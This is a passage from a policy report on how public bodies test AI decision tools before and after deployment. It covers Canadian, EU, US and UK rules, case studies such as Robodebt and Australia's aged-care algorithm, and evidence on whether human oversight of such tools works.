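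*Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) reports that public bodies often struggle to evaluate language models because they lack sets of questions with good, correct answers. Tennison chairs the panel, which advises the UK government's digital service. Ruth's council has the same problem, because it has thousands of old decisions but no summaries that anyone has checked against the files. If three caseworkers each spent an hour on every file in a set of 200, agreeing on the essential facts would take 600 hours.

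The council should keep some of those files from the developers for a final test. The transport department admits that it may have fitted the CAT to one set of human answers by repeatedly developing the tool against them.

### Drafting planning assessments

In June 2026, Inside Housing reported that councils in Barnet, Camden and Dorset were in the early stages of testing a tool for householder planning applications, such as loft conversions. The government developed it with Google DeepMind and other companies. The tool sorts and summarises applications and gives planning officers an initial assessment. The aim is to cut the average processing time from eight weeks to four, and to roll the tool out nationally by 2027 if the tests succeed. A qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before the council makes a decision.

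The councils can easily measure whether applications move faster. They could check whether the assessments are sound by having officers write their own for a random sample of applications and having colleagues grade both versions blind. The rubric should cover omissions, because if a draft leaves out a neighbour's objection about lost daylight, an officer who starts from it may approve the extension without considering the objection.

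## What official rules require before deployment

The organisations in the earlier sections mostly chose how to test their tools. Canada, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have published rules or guidance that narrow this choice. The documents differ in what an organisation has to test, who tests it, what the testers compare the results with, and who can see the results.

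### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since April 2019. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that it covers both partly and fully automated decisions. The directive does not apply to systems in a test environment, so a department can run a retrospective test without following it. A silent trial is probably also exempt, since the tool is not yet helping anyone decide. Departments must meet most of the directive's requirements before "production", when the tool starts to affect real decisions.

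It begins with a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways of reducing it, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Under the April 2023 text of the directive, the duties rose with the level:

| Level | Likely effects on people | Outside experts who review the tool | Who decides each case | Who must approve the tool |
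|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight and brief | None | The tool may decide alone | No special approval |
| 2 | Moderate and short-term | At least one | The tool may decide alone | No special approval |
| 3 | High and hard to reverse | At least one | A person makes the final decision | The department's top official |
| 4 | Very high and irreversible | At least two | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

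A federal tool that could delay a payment like Ruth's by three weeks might be at level 2, and one that could make her lose her home might be at level 3 or 4. The department answers the questions itself and has some reason to prefer the milder answers, so the outside experts' first task is to check the level. But level 1 tools get no outside review, so if a department wrongly places a tool at level 1, the check most likely to catch the mistake never happens.

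The April 2023 text requires departments to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. They must also validate that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. The testing clause does not mention the accuracy of the tool's outputs. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed adding accuracy to that clause and explicitly extending data validation to training data. It would also have required departments to record complaints and overrides (human decisions that depart from the tool's output) and use them to find faults.

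The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing and monitoring and made senior officials more accountable, which suggests that at least some of the draft's proposals were adopted. Recording overrides is useful, but it misses the tool's mistakes when staff accept them, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong flag on Ruth's application leaves no override to record.

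The outside review is the most distinctive part of the Canadian system. In its peer-review guide, the Government of Canada asks for experts with at least five years' relevant experience and suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the tool goes into production. It can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the guide encourages but does not require it to publish its response. Reviewers don't have to rerun the tool, so the public may learn that an expert found the testing adequate without learning how often the tool was wrong.

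The guide also warns about reviewers who are too close to the department, including departments that review each other's work. Yet the April 2023 text accepts experts from the National Research Council, a government body, even at level 4. Nalbandian did not consider the Council's review of the visa-triage models independent.

### The EU's duties for suppliers

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for deciding about public benefits, jobs, visas and asylum. AGORA's archived copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If Ruth lived in an EU city, the company that sold the tool would usually be the provider and her council the deployer. The provider has most of the testing duties.

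Article 10 requires the provider to keep track of where the data used to train and test the tool came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. That last duty would cover the income box on Ruth's form, where one good month's income can be mistaken for a steady wage. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider also has to look for biases and gaps. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, so the provider has to judge how many wrong records are too many.

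Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A provider could meet this duty with a clear screen and a good manual, without measuring how often caseworkers notice a wrong flag. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, doubts that people can do what such oversight rules require.

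Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale or first use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. But providers choose those measures and thresholds themselves, and for most decision tools they also certify their own compliance. Outside bodies check compliance mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for regulated products.

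### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| | AI Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
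|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for tools that decide about benefits, jobs or visas | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Real-world testing under Article 60 | Listed uses such as benefits and jobs | Also some regulated products |
| Real-world testing of AI in products such as cars and aircraft | Not covered by Article 60 | Possible under Article 60a if a member state allows it |
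| Use of sensitive personal data to check for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers, and providers of other AI systems |

For some tools, the delay may last longer than the dates suggest. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the duties start, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The 2024 Act limited this exemption by requiring systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to sell its benefits tool before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design, even if a later test suggests an improvement.

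The rule in the last row of the table could help testers who, like DWP, know too little about people's ethnicity to check for bias. Under the new Article 4a, an organisation may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect applicants, but they would also stop journalists from checking individual records, as privacy law did in Amsterdam.

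### Testing on real people in the EU

The Act doesn't cover most testing before a tool goes on sale, so a retrospective test on old files falls outside it, though data protection law still applies. The exception is testing in real-world conditions. Article 60, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces in full, lets a provider test a high-risk system on real cases before sale or first use, alone or with a deployer. The main conditions are:

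- The provider writes a testing plan, covering matters such as aims, methods, duration and the people involved, and a national authority approves it. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the approval is automatic unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- The people involved give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask for their data to be deleted.
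- Both provider and deployer oversee the test through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority.
- The system's outputs "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

To meet the last condition, a council would need to catch mistaken refusals before they did lasting harm, for instance by having a second caseworker check every refusal before it took effect. If a caseworker wrongly refuses Ruth because of a flag, the council can pay her later, but it can't undo an eviction that happened while she waited.

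Asking applicants for consent protects them better than Amsterdam's arrangement, which required them to opt out. But it can distort the result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants agree to take part, including 560 of the 900 who are eligible but only 40 of the 100 who are not. The tool catches 60% of ineligible applicants and wrongly flags about 7% of eligible ones, as in the council's silent trial. Among the volunteers, it would make 24 correct flags and about 37 mistaken ones, so its precision would be about 39%, compared with 50% among all applicants. People who need help with the rent may also not feel free to refuse.

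Police forces may skip consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. The ban on negative effects comes close to requiring a silent trial, but deleting the data makes the results harder to recheck.

The provider must report the final outcome of every test to the national authority, which can inspect a test without warning. The provider must also register the test in an EU database, but tests in policing, migration and asylum go into a section closed to the public. Article 60 does not require anyone to publish the results.

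The Omnibus added Article 60a, which mostly concerns vehicles, aircraft and, because of another change in the same law, machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests under it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, a state that allows them must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent, but not the condition that outputs be reversible. The omission is understandable because a car's braking can't be reversed, but it makes Article 60a a poor model for testing tools used to make decisions about people.

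### United States

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains the duties it sets for "high-impact AI", a category that replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Agencies must test such systems before deployment in a way that reflects real-world conditions. They must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, expected benefit and risks, and whether the data are good enough for the job. An independent reviewer within the agency checks that assessment for gaps. The agency must keep monitoring the system after launch.

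A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and requires agencies to make sure their contracts let them test what they buy. Ho and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. Canada's directive likewise reserves the government's right to test proprietary systems and to let outsiders audit them.

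Little evidence shows how well agencies have met the testing duties, and some of it predates them. In 2024, federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI and placed more than 10% of them in the two older categories, so at least 170 uses probably called for careful testing. In a 2025 survey, 41% of agencies were running small AI pilots, but only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. An inspector general reported in January 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security, which handles immigration, had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy. None of these findings shows whether a particular tool was properly tested before it affected anyone.

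The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has tested a method that agencies could use. It had people try seven AI applications in invented situations, such as planning a trip, while experts separately assessed what the applications did. The two groups often disagreed. Users of one application rated the risk of wrong or unreliable output at 5.0 out of 10, while the experts rated it at 3.6. For another, the experts rated the risk at 3.5, while testers who had tried to break the application rated it at 2.2. An agency's result may therefore depend on whom it asks to review the tool. NIST planned later rounds, but Ho and colleagues found no public sign that they were going ahead after the government reorganised its AI institute.

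### Does older law already require more?

Ho and colleagues argue that existing law already justifies stronger evaluation by US agencies. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against them and explain shortfalls. It also requires several kinds of indicator, including efficiency and outcomes, and a description of how the agency ensures that its data are accurate. Other laws on evidence and purchasing add duties. The AI memoranda are more specific, but a new administration can withdraw them, as the Trump administration did with the Biden administration's.

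Ho and colleagues also want agencies to run pilots and randomised trials that compare the tool with existing practice, including the errors people make. Benchmarks, attempts to break a system, impact assessments and audits can describe what a tool does, but they don't show whether people are better off because an agency uses it, since that requires a comparison group.

They make a good case that agencies have the authority to do this. It is less clear that the older laws would require it, and much of the evidence for doubt comes from Ho and colleagues. Some agencies treated the 1993 act as paperwork and set goals they knew they could reach. The law also lets agencies measure each goal separately. For example, the Social Security Administration aims to process initial disability claims within 215 days and expects automation to help. Its accuracy goal tracks total over- and underpayments, which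 would not show whether a particular tool had caused them. If Ruth's council measured its goals in the same way, it could report faster decisions without learning how many of the refusals were wrong.

### United Kingdom

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes testing in more detail than any of the rules above. It covers how to compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't, as in its example of the grant scheme. But it is advice, so a department can legally skip the comparison.

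The binding rules on human involvement come from data protection law. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, distinguishes between human review as a factor in whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and human review as something the law can require. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the old law nearly prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects, while the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows them if there are safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide genuine human intervention. These safeguards concern individual cases, so they don't show how often the tool is wrong.

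A council that claims its caseworkers are meaningfully involved can avoid these safeguards, so it matters what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance, which indicates its thinking but doesn't settle the definition. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, expects that a person who rubber-stamps outputs will not meet the standard, and that reviewers will need reasoning they can follow and real authority to override. It also advises checking the exact wording with the regulator.

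If caseworkers agreed with the tool far more often when they could see its flags than in a silent trial, that would be good evidence that they were following it. A low override rate on its own would be weaker evidence, because people have little reason to override an accurate tool. DLA Piper, another law firm, warns that a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them when staff have heavy caseloads. It recommends recording overrides and studying the patterns.

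### Comparisons and pass marks

| | What must be tested | By whom | Against what | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Data and model, for bias | The department, with outside review from level 2 | The department's own criteria | The public, through the review or a summary |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Data quality, bias and performance | Usually the provider | Thresholds the provider sets in advance | Mainly the provider, deployers and regulators |
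| EU real-world tests | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | The provider, alone or with a deployer | The approved testing plan | The national authority |
| US M-25-21 | Performance in realistic conditions | The agency, with an internal reviewer | The expected benefit and risks | Mainly the agency |
| UK evaluation guidance (advice only) | The tool's effect on decisions and outcomes | The organisation's evaluators | Often staff without the tool | Managers who decide whether to continue |

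None of the binding rules explicitly requires an organisation to compare a tool's outputs with human decisions before deployment. The British guidance recommends this comparison but is not binding. Of the binding rules, M-25-21 comes closest to requiring it, because an agency can hardly show an expected benefit without some idea of how well its staff perform now. But an agency could name speed as the benefit and never compare the tool's mistakes with those of its staff.

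No government has set a numerical pass mark. The EU will require providers to set one before testing, but they will usually do so without knowing how often a particular council's caseworkers are wrong. A tool that just meets a 90% accuracy threshold would make fewer mistakes than staff who are right 85% of the time, but more than staff who are right 95% of the time. Canada, the United States and Britain leave both the comparison with human judgement and the pass mark to the organisation.

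There are good reasons not to set one number for every tool, since some mistakes do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing someone rent support does far more harm than putting a chest X-ray in the wrong place in the queue, unless the patient is seriously ill. But lawmakers could let each organisation choose its own number and still require it to measure its staff's error rate first, then publish the margin it would accept and its reasons. Without that requirement, Ruth's council could check its data, write its assessment and train its caseworkers, and still switch on a tool that makes more mistakes than they do.

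## What a successful test does and does not justify

Suppose that everything goes well at Ruth's council. The records turn out to be sound, the tool passes its non-inferiority test, and caseworkers in a pilot reject 48 of the 60 mistaken flags. The head of benefits now wants to use the tool for every application. The results support that step only if five further things are true:

1. Future applications will resemble those in the test.
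2. The people who reviewed the test cases were competent and independent.
3. The standard they applied tracks correct decisions.
4. Caseworkers will use the tool as they did in the test.
5. The council would have stopped if the results had been bad.

### New cases and new versions

A test covers one period and one version of the tool, and both the applicants and the tool can change soon afterwards. Suppose 10% of the applicants in the test were self-employed, and the tool got 20% of their applications wrong but only 8% of everybody else's, for an overall error rate of 9.2%. If a local factory then closed and many of its workers went freelance, the self-employed share might rise to 30%. The overall error rate would then rise to 11.6%, even with the same tool.

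If the council knows the error rate for each group, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of applicants shifts, without running a new test. That won't work if the rent rules change or the supplier replaces the model, because the old error rates may no longer hold for any group.

Something like this happened in Australia with the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses when older people apply for publicly funded help at home. According to iTnews, the tool became mandatory in November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and an algorithm then sets the level of funding. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, criticised the system. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, explains that the government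 had given the impression that it had held trials and consultations on the current tool, when these had concerned earlier versions and an earlier law. This would fit Aged Care Guide's report that a Senate hearing learned nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch.

### When reviewers apply the wrong rule

Careful reviewers can agree with a tool because they follow the same mistaken rule. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used such a rule. The fault is easy to see because the scheme relied on simple arithmetic instead of AI.

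The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for proof that the reported figure was correct. The department demanded repayment from people who couldn't supply that proof.

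Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Tax records show A$13,000 for the year, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that he had failed to report A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights on benefits. A reviewer who repeated the division would get the same result every time, and would need his payslips to find the fault.

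Robodebt began with a pilot in 2015. Before that, officials had treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to look more closely, and compliance officers manually reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year that showed the strongest signs of overpayment. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" as the first version of the scheme, so staff presumably still did part of the work. The online version, which followed in September 2016, dropped the officer's review and left recipients to correct the income figures themselves. According to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to start as many cases in a week as the department usually started in a year.

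A pilot of the manual process could have shown that mismatches were common and that staff could pursue them, but not how many people would receive false demands once nobody looked at the files first. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported on Robodebt in 2023, concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

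But an officer's review would not have made the method lawful. The social services department had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. A test that compares outputs with human judgements can't detect this problem, because people and software can both apply an unlawful rule consistently. Lawyers have to check the rule separately.

An independent review can miss such a problem if officials mislead the reviewer or withhold information. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. According to the Royal Commission, officials had also withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers were describing essentially the same scheme. Robodebt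 continued for more than two years, until the government's chief legal adviser found in 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law.

The Ombudsman was independent of the department but depended on it for documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also wanted agencies to open their algorithms and business rules to independent experts. Those experts can't examine an automated system unless they know it exists. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a check of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions, iTnews reports.

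The standard for the aged-care tool is doubtful for a different reason, which is that its designers had experts estimate how much support people would need, given their answers to the assessment. A better method, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, would be to assess many people and then study which services led to good results for them. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Expert estimates may be the only standard available at first, but the government could follow a sample of people after launch to see whether each funding level met their needs.

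That effort is justified because an error of a single funding level can cost someone between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Aged Care Guide reports that internal reviews had upheld 92 of the tool's decisions and changed or set aside 132. That is 59% of the decisions in those two groups, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with good grounds for complaint are more likely to ask for a review. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out that the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy either. The Ombudsman asked for an independent evaluation of it.

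### Do people and tools do better together?

Even if the tool is accurate and the standard is sound, the council has to assume that caseworkers will use the flags well. Many organisations expect a person and a tool to correct each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that expectation by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system.

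The differences are given in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be combined. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. For tasks that involved choosing between set options, as Ruth's caseworker does, the shortfall was 0.27. For tasks such as writing, the combination did 0.19 better than either alone, though that gain could have been due to chance.

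The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

| Task in one of the experiments | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the tool, while people who are poor at it reject some of the tool's correct answers. Across all the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

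This is a problem for human review, because organisations often buy a tool hoping it will be more accurate than their staff. If it is, letting staff make the final decision may still improve on what they did before, but will probably lose some of the tool's accuracy. The council might accept that loss so that caseworkers can consider circumstances the tool leaves out. To judge whether the loss is acceptable, it needs results for caseworkers alone, the tool alone, and caseworkers with the tool. A silent trial with a sound reference standard can supply the first two, and a pilot can supply the third.

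In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Using AI agents to search for and read the studies allowed them to cover 420 papers. They found much the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step of the automated work, so some errors may remain.

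Explaining the AI's answer made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. In the update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Results varied so widely in both analyses that neither average can predict how a particular council's caseworkers will do.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that governments should not assume that people can supervise a tool. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, while others emphasised that staff must keep their discretion or required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume people can supervise the tool, and that most evidence contradicts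 this. People tend to override good advice and accept bad advice, and training does not remove automation bias.

His second criticism follows from the first. If the supervision doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe, which helps an agency adopt the tool. The requirement also moves the blame from the managers who chose the tool to the employee who used it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a face-recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

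In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Judges could consider its scores when sentencing, but could not let the scores determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Such a rule can contradict itself. Green argues that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

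He proposes that an agency show two things before it adopts a tool for important decisions. First, the tool must suit the decision. The more a case calls for individual judgement, and the less proven the tool is, the smaller its role should be. He thinks some uses, such as face recognition by the police, should be banned however accurate they become. Second, the agency needs evidence that people can supervise the tool. Developers would start with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public, then test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Monitoring would continue after launch.

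Ruth's council could test supervision by counting how many mistaken flags and how many correct flags caseworkers reject. In its pilot, they rejected 48 of 60 mistaken flags, or 80%, though with so few flags the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. The council needs the second count because a caseworker who rejected every flag would catch all the mistakes. If caseworkers rejected 6 of the 60 correct flags, they were distinguishing well between good and bad ones, but if they rejected 45, they were mostly ignoring the tool.

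Green reads the evidence somewhat more harshly than it warrants. He acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, though he weighs this against other studies. The meta-analyses also suggest that people usually do better with AI than without it, even if the AI alone would often have done better still. If a council's caseworkers make many mistakes, a good tool could improve their decisions despite imperfect supervision.

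That doesn't defeat Green's main proposal, because an agency can only find out whether it has such an improvement by testing people with the tool. A tougher objection is that nobody has shown that the existing process works either, so requiring proof only for the new one favours keeping the old one's mistakes. Green answers that an agency can reject a tool and still reform its process in other ways. He also points out that even perfect supervision would not justify a tool with an unjust purpose. He wants the public to have a say because whether a purpose is unjust is a political question.

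### After months of use

A laboratory test lasting a few hours can't show how people will behave after a year of mostly correct flags. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on this problem. People who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time than people whose system helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong answers, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors.

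If that happens at the council, a successful pilot could contribute to later failures, because every correct flag gives caseworkers another reason to stop checking. Spatola gives no figures for the effect or for how long it took to develop, so the council can't estimate from his account how quickly its caseworkers would become less alert. Vaccaro and colleagues' update doesn't settle the question, because its evidence can't establish longer-term effects such as whether people keep their skills.

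Workload may matter as much as habit. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it sensible for an employee to accept the tool's answer. Suppose caseworkers in the pilot spent 30 minutes on each flag and caught 80% of the mistaken ones, but the council's savings plan allows only 10 minutes per flag after the launch. The council can't assume caseworkers will still catch 80% with a third of the time. The Home Office's asylum pilots raise a similar question, because specialists screened out the flawed summaries before decision-makers saw them.

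The council could keep the 30 minutes and accept a smaller saving, or run the pilot again with 10 minutes. It could also ask caseworkers to record a preliminary decision before they see the flag, as the trainees in Toronto were to do. Green says this can help, though it also takes extra time.

### When staff cannot override the tool

In Australia, aged-care assessors decide what to enter in the form, but they can't replace the tool's decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they consider it clinically wrong. The government removed that power against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what had become of it.

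The government reasonably wanted consistent results for thousands of people, since assessors can disagree about the same person. But a fixed rule also repeats its mistakes. If it underestimates the needs of people with early dementia who answer questions confidently, it will do so in every such case.

Green's proposal counts against the ban on overrides, even though he doubts that people override tools well. Deciding how much care a person needs calls for individual judgement, and this tool has not been publicly shown to work, so he would leave the decision to people. The department could also learn from overrides where assessors think the rules fail. Even if assessors cannot override the tool, they could write down their own choice of level before seeing its answer, and a clinical panel could examine the largest differences.

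The Ombudsman called the implementation "unreasonable" and recommended changing the law so that assessors could override mistaken decisions, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The Senate has passed a bill allowing this, but the lower house had not as of the latest iTnews account. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to offer a way to seek review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reported in late November that a Senate committee had also called for an override.

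The option to override the tool would help only if assessors had the time and confidence to use it. If each override required three forms and a supervisor's signature, a low override rate would show little about the tool's quality.

### A human decision at the wrong step

A person with full power over the final decision may still be unable to prevent the harm a tool causes earlier in the process. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trialling a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will always decide what happens to the selected claims (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

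That stops a model from cutting people's benefits by itself, but it doesn't protect them from an unnecessary review, which can be stressful and intrusive. The model has already selected the case for review by the time a member of staff opens the file. As with DWP's advances model, correct decisions by staff would not remove an unequal burden on one group.

According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, which gives the trial a baseline. DWP also needs to count the reviews that find no error, because carrying out more reviews could increase that number even if a larger share of them found errors.

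DWP could test the selection itself by randomly dividing part of the caseload between the model and the existing method, without telling reviewers which had chosen each claim. It could then compare the two methods on errors found, needless reviews, and the burden on different groups. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential out of a fair concern that people could evade it, but it could still publish results by group or let an outside auditor see the criteria in private.

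The department's top official, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Outsiders cannot judge that commitment without knowing what performance the department expects.

### Would anyone have stopped the project?

The council's willingness to stop affects how much confidence a good result justifies. Suppose half of the tools on the market are good enough. A good tool has an 80% chance of passing the council's test and a bad one has a 10% chance. If the council tests a tool once and accepts the result, a tool that passes has an 89% chance of being good.

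Now suppose that after every failure the supplier makes a small change that doesn't improve the tool, and the council tests it again on new cases, up to five times. A bad tool then has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that a passing tool is good falls to 71%. If the council would have reported a pass whatever happened, that chance is 50%, the same as before testing.

Managers can drift into this without being dishonest. Suppose the council has already spent £300,000 on the tool. Switching the tool on won't recover that money, so the sum shouldn't affect the decision. But the manager who approved the purchase may have to explain the loss, so another three months of adjustments will look more attractive than stopping. Stopping becomes even harder once the council has put the expected savings into next year's budget, because someone has to find the money elsewhere.

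A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt as a budget measure on 25 March 2015. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the scheme began with a pilot later that year, but Services Australia dates the pilot to early 2015. Either way, the committee had at most a few months of results. The proposal did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle, so the committee had the power to stop the scheme but was not given the main reasons to do so. The Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal.

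In 2014 Tenille Collins, who worked in compliance, expressed reservations about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other staff told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. The Royal Commission's preface, excerpted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed launch and officials who went to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings.

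The council should therefore give the power to stop the tool to someone who did not commission it and whose budget does not depend on it. That person needs the raw counts as well as the project team's summary, and caseworkers need a way to contact that person without going through their managers. Amsterdam came closer to this arrangement, because an alderman ended Smart Check even though the project manager wanted more time.

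### Comparing four precautions

Organisations can use four main precautions to make the step from test to use safer. Each protects against a different failure:

| Precaution | What it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Managers who look for a threshold the tool happens to pass | The target is too easy or leaves out a serious harm |
| Independent reviewers | Mistakes that insiders share or conceal | The organisation withholds documents |
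| Staged release | Harm to many people at once | Staff drop a check between stages |
| Continued blind sampling | Changes in the applicants, the tool or staff habits | Nobody acts on the results |

Fixed criteria take little effort to set, and they make the fifth assumption easier to believe. The council should publish them before the test and include a minimum for supervision, such as catching at least 75% of mistaken flags. The pilot's result of 48 out of 60 would not have firmly established that this minimum was met, because the true rate could be as low as 68%. The council would then have to extend the pilot by a number of cases it had also set beforehand. But fixed criteria would not have prevented Robodebt's failure if officials had measured success by the number of debts raised.

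Independent reviewers are more likely to question the measure itself. They are especially useful for finding legal faults and questioning rules that everyone inside the organisation takes for granted. However, they usually see the tool at only one point in time, and caseworkers may behave differently a year later.

In a staged release, the council might start with one team, then expand to a quarter of its teams, then to all of them. If it chooses at random which teams start first, it can compare them with the others. Each stage has to use the same version of the tool and the same staffing as the next, or the council will repeat the mistake of testing a process that includes human checks and then expanding it without them.

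Blind sampling is the best protection against gradual change. Each month the council could pick 50 applications at random and have caseworkers decide them without seeing the tool's flags, while investigators establish the right answers. If the tool's error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the council would need about 315 investigated cases, or just over six months of samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, though a serious failure would show up sooner.

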